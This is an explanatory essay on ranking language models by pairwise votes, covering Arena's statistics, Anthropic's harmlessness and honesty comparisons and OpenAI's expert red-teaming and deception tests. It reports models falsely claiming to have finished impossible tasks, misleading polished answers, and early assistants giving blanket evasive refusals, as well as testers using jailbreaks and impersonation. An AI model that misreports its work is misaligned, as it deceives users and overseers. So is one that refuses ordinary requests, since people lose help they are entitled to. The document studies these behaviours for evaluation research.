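# Ranking language models on safety and honesty by pairwise votes

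## How pairwise votes become a ranking, and what a ranking can say about safety

An arena is a system that ranks language models by asking people to compare their answers. A person sees two answers to the same prompt, without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for the better one. A statistical fit then turns the votes into one score per model, much as chess federations turn game results into ratings. The best-known arena opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the academic group LMSYS. It later became a company called LMArena, now called Arena. On 22 November, the company's main text leaderboard (Arena, 2026) ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes.

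These rankings measure which answers people like. Whether the same procedure could also rank models by safety or honesty is a separate question. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studied helpfulness but not safety, and noted that safety might need a parallel mechanism. Some obstacles to ranking models by safety or honesty come from voters, and others come from developers who compete for rank. A few follow from the arithmetic and would remain even if every voter were careful and every developer scrupulous.

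### From prompt to vote

Chatbot Arena calls each comparison a battle. The user types any prompt, the site picks two models, and their answers appear side by side. A user who cannot decide may keep chatting with both. The battle ends when the user votes for one answer or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast with the names visible do not count.

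Voters get no rubric. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise voting because it doesn't require one, and a shared grading scale is hard to impose on some 90,000 strangers. But a vote records only which answer someone preferred, not why. Someone who picks an answer because it is shorter casts the same vote as someone who picks it because it is safer, and groups of voters differ in what they reward.

Users also decide what the models are asked. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 3% of requests as unsafe in the data Chiang and colleagues analysed, which covered about 240,000 votes up to January 2024. Before computing the rankings, the operators remove conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering (under 4% of votes when the company tightened the filter in July 2025) and thin out prompts that recur very often (around 10%), according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*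 (2026).

### From votes to scores

Chatbot Arena began with the Elo system from chess. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch post of 3 May, an open model called Vicuna-13B stood first with a rating of 1169. If a and b are the ratings of models A and B, Elo's prediction is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

so that equal ratings mean an even chance and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After each game, A's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

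new a = a + K × (result − P(A beats B))

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K sets how far a single game can shift a rating.

The order of battles matters under this rule. Suppose K is 32 and both models start at 1000. A wins the first battle and rises to 1016, while B drops to 984. B wins the second battle and gains about 17.5 points instead of 16 because it had the lower rating. B ends near 1001.5 and A near 998.5. Each model has won once, but B ranks higher because its win came second.

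Elo ratings change with each game, which suits chess players who improve over the years, but a released language model mostly stays the same. On 7 December 2023, LMSYS announced in a second post, *Chatbot Arena*, that it would replace the Elo updates with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each model's strength as fixed. According to Arena's copy of the post, the operators hold the full record of battles in one place, so they don't need a rule that players can apply game by game. The Elo ratings had also been unstable. The operators had steadied them by shuffling the battles into 1,000 different orders, but the resulting confidence intervals were too wide. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that a score updated after each game never settles, which lets it follow a changing population, while a score fitted to all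 games at once converges on the true value if there is one.

A fixed strength can describe a model only if the model doesn't change, so the operators rank dated versions of a product separately. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 scored 1201 and 1152, a gap of 49 points under one product name. Developers can change a hosted model without notice. A safety ranking would have the same problem, probably with more serious consequences.

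The Bradley-Terry formula has the same shape as Elo's, with the natural exponential in place of powers of ten:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Multiplying the scores by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, puts them on the chess scale, which is why people still call them Elo scores. But they are calculated differently, by maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The fit takes the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to each vote's actual outcome, adds these up, and adjusts the scores until the sum is as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives a condition that is easy to check by hand, which is that each model's predicted number of wins, summed over its opponents, must equal its actual number of wins.

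Take three models, X, Y and Z, with 100 invented battles for each pair. X beats Y 70 to 30, Y beats Z 70 to 30, and X beats Z 80 to 20. X then has 150 wins, Y has 100 and Z has 50. By symmetry Y sits halfway between the others, so put Y at 0, X at d and Z at −d. The condition for X becomes

100 / (1 + e^(−d)) + 100 / (1 + e^(−2d)) = 150

which gives d ≈ 0.756, or 131 points on the chess scale.

| Pair | Votes | Observed share | Share the scores predict |
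|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 70–30 | 70% | 68.1% |
| Y against Z | 70–30 | 70% | 68.1% |
| X against Z | 80–20 | 80% | 81.9% |

No row matches exactly, because the votes supply three percentages but the scores of three models have only two independent differences. The misfit is small here, but it can be larger. Suppose X beats Y 60 to 40, Y beats Z 60 to 40, and Z beats X 60 to 40. Each model then has 100 wins in 200 battles, so the fit gives all three the same score and wrongly predicts an even split for every pair.

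In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) explain that ranking models from pairwise votes this way assumes the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two models' scores. Under this assumption, if X wins at least half the time against Y, and Y does against Z, then X must beat Z at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. This rules out cycles in which X usually beats Y, Y usually beats Z, and Z usually beats X.

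A single score per model also combines results from different kinds of prompts. Suppose a cautious model wins 90% of its battles against a rival on the 3% of prompts that a filter flags as unsafe, and 48% of its battles on the rest. It wins 49.3% overall, so it ranks below the rival even though it wins far more often on the prompts where safety is most at issue.

### Ties, intervals and style

The plain Bradley-Terry formula does not account for ties. Chatbot Arena's operators counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, which keeps the fit simple but hides how often a model lost. A model that wins 20 battles, loses none and ties 80 gets credit for 60 wins out of 100, the same as a model that wins 60, loses 40 and never ties. For a question about safety, those records are very different, because voters never judged the first model's answer to be the worse one.

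Older statistical models treat ties as a separate outcome. In Rao and Kupper's model, judges call a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. Davidson's model adds a term for ties, which is largest when the two language models are equally strong. Ameli and colleagues applied both to Chatbot Arena's votes and found errors above 10% in the predicted ties. Letting the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair cut those errors by a factor of about 100.

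A score also needs an interval, because another sample of voters would have produced a slightly different score. The operators used to compute intervals by bootstrapping, redrawing the votes at random many times and refitting the scores each time. Since July 2025 they have used a formula instead. They also give more weight to pairs of models that have been compared less often, which widens the intervals somewhat. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, reports 95% intervals in its worked example.

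LMArena uses the intervals to calculate a "rank spread", the best and worst place that a model could plausibly hold. The best place is one plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's own. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reprints the figures every week. Its *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), of 30 November, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon second at 1520 ± 5, and by LMArena's rule the model could be anywhere from first to fourth.

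These intervals cover only sampling error. Chiang and colleagues point out that their method of computing them stays valid even when the Bradley-Terry formula is false, but the interval then surrounds the best-fitting single number, which may fit poorly. The intervals do not account for problems that all the voters overlook. Even when the intervals are narrow, a small set of votes may decide the order at the top.

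One shared tendency among voters did get a correction. People like long, well-formatted answers, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post of 28 August, introduced a way to separate that liking from the rest. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, give the details. They add terms to the exponent:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × z))

Here z measures a difference in style between the two answers, and g is a weight fitted to all votes together. For length, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens (word fragments) make z large for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but close to zero for answers of 500 and 520. Other terms cover headers, bold text and lists. The scores a and b then describe how the models would fare if their answers had the same style. Length mattered far more than formatting. With the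 correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

The same method can adjust for other influences. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) extended it to emojis and emotional tone. In May 2026 Arena added terms for a bias towards the answer on the left and for the advantage a model has when another model from the same company wrote the earlier turns of the conversation.

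Controlling for style has limits, which Li and colleagues acknowledge. The votes come from ordinary use rather than an experiment, so if better answers also tend to be longer, the fit may attribute some of their quality to length. Somebody also has to decide what counts as style. Li and colleagues mention words typical of refusals as one possible term, and including it would score the models as though they refused equally often. That may be reasonable for a ranking of general quality, but it would remove much of the behaviour that a safety ranking is meant to measure.

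### What a voter can see in one answer

"Safe" and "honest" cover several properties, and in practice a model can have one without the others. Harmlessness means not giving help or content that causes harm. Honesty means not asserting what the model has reason to think false, and not misreporting what it did or how sure it is. Factuality is narrower and concerns only whether the checkable claims in an answer are true, whatever the model "believes". For example, a model may repeat a popular misconception from its training data without being dishonest. Claiming to have run a test it never ran is dishonest, even if the code works.

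Voters can recognize some harms without expertise, such as an insult or an answer that tries to explain how to make a poison. It is harder for them to tell whether the instructions would work, or whether kindly worded medical advice would hurt someone who followed it. The voter is also the person who asked the question, so a user who wanted the poison instructions may well prefer the answer that provides them.

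Voters can spot factual errors if they know the subject or look things up, but most probably do neither. Chiang and colleagues have some evidence on how much this matters. They drew random samples of 160 battles and had graduate students at Berkeley judge them again, blind, with a search engine and instructions to check the facts, which took three to five minutes per battle. In battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker Llama-2-13B, ordinary voters had preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time, while the two students preferred it 89.4% and 86.9% of the time. Those rates would increase its lead on the chess scale from about 254 points to between 329 and 370.

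Voters agreed with experts in 73% to 83% of cases, while experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. The authors attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They concluded that the votes were of decent quality, which seems fair for their purpose, since the stronger model won whether voters or experts judged. But if two models were similarly fluent and differed mainly in how often they got things wrong, voters who overlooked errors would miss most of the difference between them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested human and model judges on deliberately flawed answers and found that both were too lenient towards answers with factual errors.

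Honesty is the hardest of these properties to detect. A lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the answer, such as a log of what the model did or its replies to the same question in other settings. Seeing a second answer helps a little, because if the two contradict each other, at least one is false and the voter has a reason to look closer. But a contradiction is evidence about factuality, not honesty. Asking a model who made it is one test of honesty, but Arena's filters are meant to discard those conversations, so a false reply would not lower the model's ranking.

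### A score has no zero

Adding 100 points to every model's score on a leaderboard leaves each predicted win rate unchanged, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The votes therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, which has to be set by convention. Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero, and Ameli and colleagues set the average score to zero.

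For chat quality, it hardly matters that the scores are only relative, since a user who must pick some model only needs to know which is better. But safety questions often involve a threshold. A hospital or a regulator wants to know whether a model fails too often to use at all, and a model can rank first and still fail too often. If every model gave dangerous advice in one answer out of ten, the one that phrased it best could still come first. If all of them became safer by the same amount, the scores might not change.

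The "both are bad" button is the only way voters can give an absolute judgement. A statistical fit that allows only wins, losses and ties (counted as half of each) can at most record that judgement as a tie, which makes two dangerous answers look the same as two excellent ones. Arena now also draws battles from ordinary one-to-one chats, where it uses only votes in which the user picked a winner.

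### Rare failures

Many of the failures that matter for safety are rare, and rare events hardly move a score. Let model A fail on 1 prompt in 10,000 and model B on 1 in 100. Make the voters better than real ones: whenever exactly one of the two answers is a failure, they notice it and vote for the other. In all other battles they split evenly. Write f for a failure rate. The terms for double failures cancel, and what remains is

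P(A beats B) = ½ + (f of B − f of A) / 2 = 0.5 + 0.0099 / 2 ≈ 0.505

A is a hundred times as reliable and wins about 50.5% of the battles, a lead of roughly 3.4 Elo points.

Confirming even that lead takes tens of thousands of votes in battles between A and B. With n votes and a win rate near one half, the 95% interval extends about 0.98/√n to either side. A's win rate is 0.00495 from an even split, and the interval's reach to either side shrinks to that distance at around 39,000 votes. With that many votes, the chance of a clear result is still only about one in two. Raising it to four in five takes about 80,000 votes.

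The same calculation on the chess scale gives a half-width of about 681/√n points for a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents. For models with many votes, this is slightly lower than the figures in the table that IT之家 reprinted on 30 November, as expected given Arena's reweighting.

| Model | Score and interval | Votes | 681/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 | 10.4 |
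| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 4.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,277 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 | 2.3 |

The intervals narrow as votes accumulate. In the 19 October table that IT之家 (2026) carried, Gemini 4 Argon had ± 9 on 4,892 votes. But an interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many. Even the difference between two models with ± 3 each would be uncertain by about 4 points, which is more than the lead in the example.

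Those vote counts also combine votes against all opponents. The 427 models on the Arena leaderboard form 90,951 possible pairs, so 9.2 million votes average about 100 per pair. Votes are spread very unevenly, and battles against shared opponents add indirect evidence about a pair, but any given pair is unlikely to have 39,000 direct votes.

Because the formula uses the difference between the failure rates, not their ratio, telling models apart takes more votes as they improve. If one model fails once in 10,000 prompts and another once in a million, the ratio is again a hundred to one, but separating them would take about 390 million direct votes, over forty times as many as the leaderboard has collected for all its models.

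So many votes are needed mainly because of the battles in which nothing goes wrong. These make up about 99% of the total in the first example, and the vote in each is effectively a coin flip. A scored safety test avoids these coin flips by giving each model fixed prompts and reporting how often it fails. If the graders were as good at spotting failures as the voters imagined here, 1,000 prompts per model would typically turn up about ten failures from B and none from A, which is enough to tell them apart.

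An arena can get much of the same benefit by choosing its prompts. Suppose testers write prompts on which B fails one time in five and A one time in 500. A then wins about 60% of the battles, its lead grows to about 70 points, and around 100 votes are enough. This score describes how the models handle those prompts. How often a user would meet such a failure in ordinary use depends on how common those kinds of prompts are, which the votes do not measure.

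## Harmlessness and honesty comparisons run by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic used pairwise votes to compare models on harmlessness a year before Chatbot Arena opened. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat assistants on people's choices between two answers, then collected more such choices to evaluate the assistants. Unlike Chatbot Arena, Anthropic gave its voters a specific question to answer, and it scored votes on helpfulness and harm separately.

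### Separate votes on help and harm

Paid crowdworkers cast the votes. US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk supplied about 80% of the data, and freelancers from Upwork supplied the rest. The researchers chose a regular group of about 30 voters by how well they wrote, guessing that people who hold more interesting conversations also judge answers better. A larger, less closely managed pool worked mainly on the adversarial task.

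That guess had mixed results. On about 320 examples, the researchers' own choices matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Chatbot Arena's voters agreed with experts more often than that. The prompts and models were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but telling voters what question to answer evidently doesn't make them vote alike.

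Workers chatted with the assistant, saw two answers at each turn, and continued from the one they chose. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the red-team task (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults), they tried to get the assistant to use toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more *harmful* answer. The researchers mostly let workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. They collected about 118,000 choices on helpfulness and 44,000 on harm. Of the harm choices, 42,000 came from chats with the project's earliest model.

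To compare two models, the researchers had each write one of the two answers and fitted Elo scores to the win rates. The assistant trained only on helpfulness votes was far easier to push into harmful answers than the one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness votes. But workers preferred the helpfulness-only assistant when judging helpfulness alone. The paper reports these gaps only in plots.

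Bai and colleagues also have more direct evidence that the two criteria conflict. They trained preference models, which predict how people will vote, on varying mixtures of the two datasets. A preference model trained only on helpfulness votes did much worse than chance at predicting the harm votes, so it must usually have favoured the answer that red-teamers had marked as more harmful. One trained only on harm votes likewise did much worse than chance at predicting the helpfulness votes. I think this is the best argument for separate criteria, because a ranking by general helpfulness could put models in roughly the wrong order on dangerous prompts. When trained on both kinds of vote, larger preference models did better than smaller ones.

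The harm score also had a problem, because a flat refusal such as "I can't answer that" gives no help with a harmful request and is therefore hard to beat. Earlier in the project, many of the assistants had learned to give the same response to every mildly sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. The researchers would have preferred an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it. But their workers had been picking the worse answer at each turn, so the data contained few examples of handling a harmful request well.

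The researchers did not score honesty separately. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and, in a longer version of the instructions, asked them to check facts, but didn't expect much checking. Workers often preferred answers with broken web links, even though links are easy to check. Honesty also counted in the harm votes to some extent, because a message to the regular workers suggested treating factual inaccuracy as harmful when the information was important.

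The preference models learned the same weakness. In their three most confident mistakes on a separate set of test questions, they scored a polished but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, the polished answer got the number of electors in a US presidential election wrong. The researchers concluded that people stop penalizing errors that are subtle enough, and that human feedback probably isn't the best way to make models honest. The same reasoning applies to using votes to rank models by honesty.

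Even the helpfulness scores depended on the prompts. The researchers hired professional writers to compose model conversations and had crowdworkers compare the writers' answers with the assistants'. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful-and-harmless assistant to the writers 56% of the time and the helpful-only assistant to the writers 51% of the time. On the Elo scale used in chess, those are leads of about 42 and 7 points, which puts the helpful-and-harmless assistant about 35 points ahead of the helpful-only one, although it had trailed in the direct votes on helpfulness. The researchers attribute the difference to the writers' prompts, which were unlike the ones crowdworkers usually write.

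### A new instruction and a smaller gap

In a second Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to remove human votes on harm from the training. Instead of crowdworkers, they had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers according to a written principle, which they drew at random from a list of 16. People still supplied the helpfulness votes for training and judged the finished models.

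For that final judgement the team collected 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots (copies of the models saved at different points in training). Each comparison involves two snapshots, so an even spread would give each one about 680 harmlessness votes, or an uncertainty of about 26 Elo points either way by the rule of thumb from the previous section. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because one conversation produces several votes from the same person. These votes are enough to establish a big gap between training methods but not to rank all 24 snapshots.

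The team also changed the question, asking crowdworkers to choose the more harmless answer and, if two were equally harmless, to prefer the one that engaged with the request over the one that evaded it. The harmlessness gap between the helpful-only assistant and the helpful-and-harmless one was much smaller than in April. Bai and colleagues think the new instruction narrowed the gap, since the helpful-and-harmless assistant was the evasive one. That seems likely, but the test wasn't controlled, because the crowdworkers now came from another company, Surge AI, and the underlying models had changed too.

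A second measure in the same paper makes the explanation more convincing. In earlier experiments, workers had talked to one model at a time and rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they got it to produce something harmful. The team trained a language model to predict those ratings, then used it to score 256 answers from each snapshot to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. On this absolute scale, the helpful-and-harmless assistant became steadily less harmful throughout training, even though its harmlessness Elo score fell in the later stages.

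| Assistant | Harmlessness Elo, late in training | Predicted harm on the 0–4 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | Falls | Rises |
| Helpful and harmless | Falls | Falls |

The Elo scores and absolute ratings agree for the helpful-only assistant but move in opposite directions for the other one. That assistant was probably becoming less harmful but more evasive, and voters had been told to mark evasiveness down. The authors acknowledge that the absolute ratings are also imperfect, because one worker may give a 2 where another would give a 3. Still, someone who read only the Elo plot could conclude that further training had made that assistant more dangerous.

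The new instruction also happened to suit the new method. The team wanted to build an assistant that never evades, and told voters to prefer answers that don't evade. Its main rival was trained on votes collected under the old instruction, which probably rewarded evasion. The constitutional models scored as significantly more harmless than the rivals. I don't think the comparison was unfair, since explaining a refusal is arguably better behaviour and the paper states the instruction openly. But the "harmlessness" score now measured both harmlessness and how well a model handled refusals. A developer that writes both the training objective and the voting instruction can unintentionally make them more alike.

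Another problem was that the December comparisons asked workers to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful answer. The April paper had already noted that some workers in early trials got confused by this combination and entered the wrong choice.

### A third score for honesty

The model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023, gave separate Elo scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Scoring honesty separately lets readers see whether a model gains on one criterion while losing on another, but it gives voters no more evidence to judge by. The crowdworkers who rewarded dead links in 2022 had already been told to choose the honest answer, so a separate honesty vote would presumably still measure how honest an answer looks.

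Anthropic's announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), also claimed that the model was less likely to produce harmful outputs. TechNewsWorld reported the company's more specific claim that Claude 2 was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. That figure came from an automated test on a large set of harmful prompts, with regular manual checks. An Elo score couldn't have supported it because Elo scores are only relative.

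Anthropic continued to use pairwise votes to judge capability. In 2024, it asked raters to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet under task-specific instructions and compared the model with the older Claude 3 Opus. Domain experts preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 82% of comparisons in law and 73% in both finance and philosophy. Experts are useful for judging safety too, because a lawyer can notice a bad legal answer that would persuade a layperson.

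### Twenty-five experts on attack planning

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) has the clearest example of an expert vote on safety. OpenAI recruited 25 red-teamers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security to find out how useful GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, would be to someone planning a violent attack. The interface sent each message to both that model and its predecessor, o3, without showing which was which.

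The experts chose their own approaches. They asked about the physical security of sensitive sites and people, making and using deadly weapons, and gathering information on a target. Some posed as authorities or claimed a legitimate safety need. They compared the two models' answers throughout each conversation and wrote a detailed assessment at the end. They also judged how well their jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) worked and how useful the resulting information would be to an attacker.

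OpenAI reports that the experts rated gpt-5-thinking the safer model 65.1% of the time, with a 95% interval from 63.7% to 66.5%. That is a lead of about 108 points on the Elo scale used in chess. The company attributes the result partly to the level of detail in the answers and partly to "safe completions", a training method in which the model gives as much help as safety policy allows instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal.

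The interval looks too narrow to me. It would take about 4,450 independent votes, or nearly 180 from each of the 25 experts, to get one this narrow. OpenAI doesn't report the number of votes, and votes from the same person aren't independent. If the experts' personal win rates for gpt-5-thinking varied with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, their average would be uncertain by about 6 points either way, four times the published figure. OpenAI normalized the ratings by conversation and by user but doesn't explain how. This may keep the most prolific testers from dominating. Even with the wider interval, gpt-5-thinking would be clearly ahead.

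OpenAI also calls the effect "large", citing a value of 0.61 for Cohen's h, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions. The two proportions are 65.1% and its complement, 34.9%, so they describe the same result. Comparing 65.1% with an even split gives an h of about 0.31. Neither value is large by Cohen's usual benchmarks (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large).

In the same document, OpenAI reports a scored safety test that combines known jailbreaks with prompts about violence. In that test, 99.9% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and 99.2% of o3's contained no unsafe content. If the experts had noticed every failure and voted on nothing else, that difference would have given gpt-5-thinking a win rate of only 50.35%. For failures alone to produce the 65.1% win rate, o3's failure rate would have had to be 30 percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking's. The experts may well have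 found harder prompts than the test contained. But OpenAI's explanation is that the models differed in how much detail they gave, which suggests that the experts were often judging which of two answers was more dangerous when a pass-or-fail test might have scored both the same.

Expert votes have an advantage over OpenAI's standard test for disallowed content, which OpenAI says no longer gives a useful signal because recent models are close to perfect on it. Comparing two answers can still show a difference when both would pass, but the voter has to know which details matter. A former intelligence officer can see that one answer left out the step an attacker would need, while a layperson might pick the other because its warning is sterner.

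The win rate doesn't measure how often either model gave real help with an attack. The experts assessed that too, but OpenAI published no figure. The result also doesn't extend to other kinds of safety. Microsoft's red team, which also tested gpt-5-thinking, judged it safer than o3 on dangerous capabilities and on content, but found that it could respond better to some users in mental or emotional distress.

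### Scored tests beside the votes

The expert vote was a small part of the GPT-5 evaluation, which involved more than 400 outside testers. Most of the safety figures came from scored tests, and the honesty figures show why a vote would have been a poor substitute. OpenAI gave the models tasks they couldn't complete, such as coding jobs without a network connection or questions about a missing image, and measured how often they pretended to have completed them.

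| Test | Measure | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | Deceptive answers | 17% | 47% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive answers | 11% | 61% |
| Question about a missing image | Deceptive answers | 9% | 87% |
| Sample of realistic conversations | Answers flagged by a monitor | 2.1% | 4.8% |

In the first three tests, the experimenters know the truth because they set up the situation. A voter who saw only a confident description of the missing image would have no reason to doubt it. In the last test, a monitor read the model's written reasoning, which ordinary voters don't see. When the monitor flagged an answer as deceptive, it was correct about 81% of the time, and it caught about 84% of the deceptive answers.

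OpenAI used a different kind of judge for factuality, a language model with web access. Human checkers agreed with it on 75% of claims. When OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, it found that the model had usually caught an error the humans missed. By this judge's grading, gpt-5-thinking gave 78% fewer answers with a major factual error than o3.

OpenAI's cards from 2026 continue with scored tests and compare each model with the company's own earlier ones. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the main baseline is GPT-5.2 Thinking. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI gives scores on deliberately challenging prompts for four generations at once. These are the results for violent illicit behaviour, where a higher score is better:

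| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.959 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.925 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.934 |

If the scores are shares of acceptable answers, as they were in the GPT-5 version of this test, GPT-5.5 Instant failed on 6.6% of these prompts and GPT-5.2 Instant on 4.1%. OpenAI warns that the results vary somewhat between runs, and the tests leave out the safeguards used in the product. Even so, the newest model looks better than GPT-5.3 but worse than GPT-5.2, and a single blind comparison would not have shown both results.

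OpenAI also turned attack planning into a scored test. The GPT-5 card's addendum on sensitive conversations reports scores of 1.000 and 0.995 for two versions of GPT-5 on attack-planning requests that include an image. Scores that close to perfect leave almost no room to detect progress, which is when the expert comparison had been useful. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI dropped the separate image test because its tests for disallowed content cover the same harms. It still involved people before releasing the model: it ran targeted red-teaming on cybersecurity and biology and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

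### Developers as their own examiners

These comparisons are better designed for measuring safety than an open arena is. The voters know what they are judging, and the prompts concentrate on cases where something can go wrong. OpenAI's voters also knew more about the subject than an ordinary user would.

The weakness is that the developer decides nearly everything else. It picks the opposing model, and the GPT-5.5 Instant table shows how much the result can depend on that choice. It writes the instructions, which alone may have shrunk Anthropic's harmlessness gap. It also decides whether to publish the results. I know of no sign that either company rigged a comparison, but readers can't tell whether one was designed carefully or set up to flatter the developer's model.

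Blinding hides the models' names, but OpenAI's experts could still have learned to recognize the model that tends to offer a partial answer. It is not known whether they did, but they had only two models to tell apart, and each expert cast perhaps a hundred or more votes.

Publishing the votes would let outsiders refit the scores, check whether a few people drove the result, and recalculate the intervals. Anthropic released its 2022 helpfulness comparisons and said it would release the harmlessness ones later. OpenAI published only the totals from its attack-planning exercise. A full record would include the prompts that worked best and the answers they produced, which is a decent reason to withhold it. But OpenAI could have published the number of votes and each expert's win rate without helping any attacker.

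The results also can't be combined across companies. Anthropic's Elo scores compare only its own models, and OpenAI's win rate compares gpt-5-thinking only with o3. With no battles between the two groups, any number of points could separate them, so a 65% win rate over o3 on attack planning doesn't indicate how gpt-5-thinking would do against Claude. Anthropic's two papers from 2022 don't share a scale either, because the instruction changed between them.

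In April 2022 Bai and colleagues suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could collect high-quality comparisons of AI behaviour, with a wider set of people deciding what to collect. If that organization also put models from different companies into the same battles, under one instruction, it could address both the conflict of interest and the missing common scale. Bai and colleagues also imagined developers training on the data as well as using it for evaluation. That would be a mistake for a ranking, because a model trained on the voters' preferences would learn to win their votes, including the votes they cast for convincing errors.

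## How Chatbot Arena voters treat refusals

Unlike Anthropic's crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena voters aren't told whether to judge help or harm, so they don't have to give a model credit for declining a dangerous request. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) found that answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of their battles, while ordinary answers won 36%.

### Finding the refusals

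Pasch started with 57,477 battles from a public Chatbot Arena dataset and kept the 49,938 in which the user sent a single prompt and then voted. He excluded longer conversations because the user may have tried to talk a model out of its first refusal, which makes the final vote hard to interpret. The battles he kept contain 99,876 answers, so he trained a classifier to sort them.

To get training examples, he searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", found about 6,700 battles, and labelled both answers in 1,750 of them by hand. A refusal leaves the request unanswered, while a disclaimer states a concern but attempts the task. He called either one ethical if the model cited law, safety or propriety, and technical if it cited its own limits, such as having no access to live data. If the model declines to discuss illegal drugs but offers legal alternatives, the answer still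 counts as an ethical refusal. A bare "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" in reply to a question about hacking also counts as one.

The classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large language model, matched the hand labels on 88% of the answers Pasch held back for testing. It probably made other mistakes on the full dataset, where refusals are much rarer than in the training sample. But mislabelling ordinary answers as refusals would have raised the refusals' win rate towards 36%, making the penalty look smaller than it was.

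### What a refusal costs

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

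When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time. Their overall win rate is higher because some of their opponents also refused or added disclaimers. Battles between two refusals probably account for many of the ties. Voters could choose either "tie" or "both are bad", but Pasch reports a single figure for ties, so his table doesn't show whether voters found both refusals acceptable or both useless.

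These win rates give a rough idea of how much refusing lowers a model's rating. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals have a win rate of 28.5%, compared with 51.5% for ordinary answers. A model of average strength would then lose about 1.6 points on the chess scale for each percentage point of prompts it refuses on ethical grounds. Refusing 2.7% of prompts would lower its rating by about 4 points, and refusing 10% by about 16. The leading models on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard mostly have intervals of ± 3 to ± 5, so a developer might gain a few places by training a model to refuse less. This assumes that the model would do as well as usual on the prompts it stopped refusing, and that voters still behave as they did in Pasch's data, which covers models from 2024 or earlier.

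Refusals may be penalized partly because they are short and voters like long answers. Pasch therefore ran a regression that controlled for answer length, similarity to the prompt, the models involved and the kind of answer the opponent gave. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical one by 21. Arena's style control would presumably leave most of the penalty in place.

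Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Chatbot Arena votes to model how users choose between language models. They found that proprietary models give better answers than open-source ones but refuse more often, which lets weaker open-source models compete on risky prompts. A high win rate on those prompts may partly reflect a model's willingness to answer.

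### Warnings, explanations and admissions of ignorance

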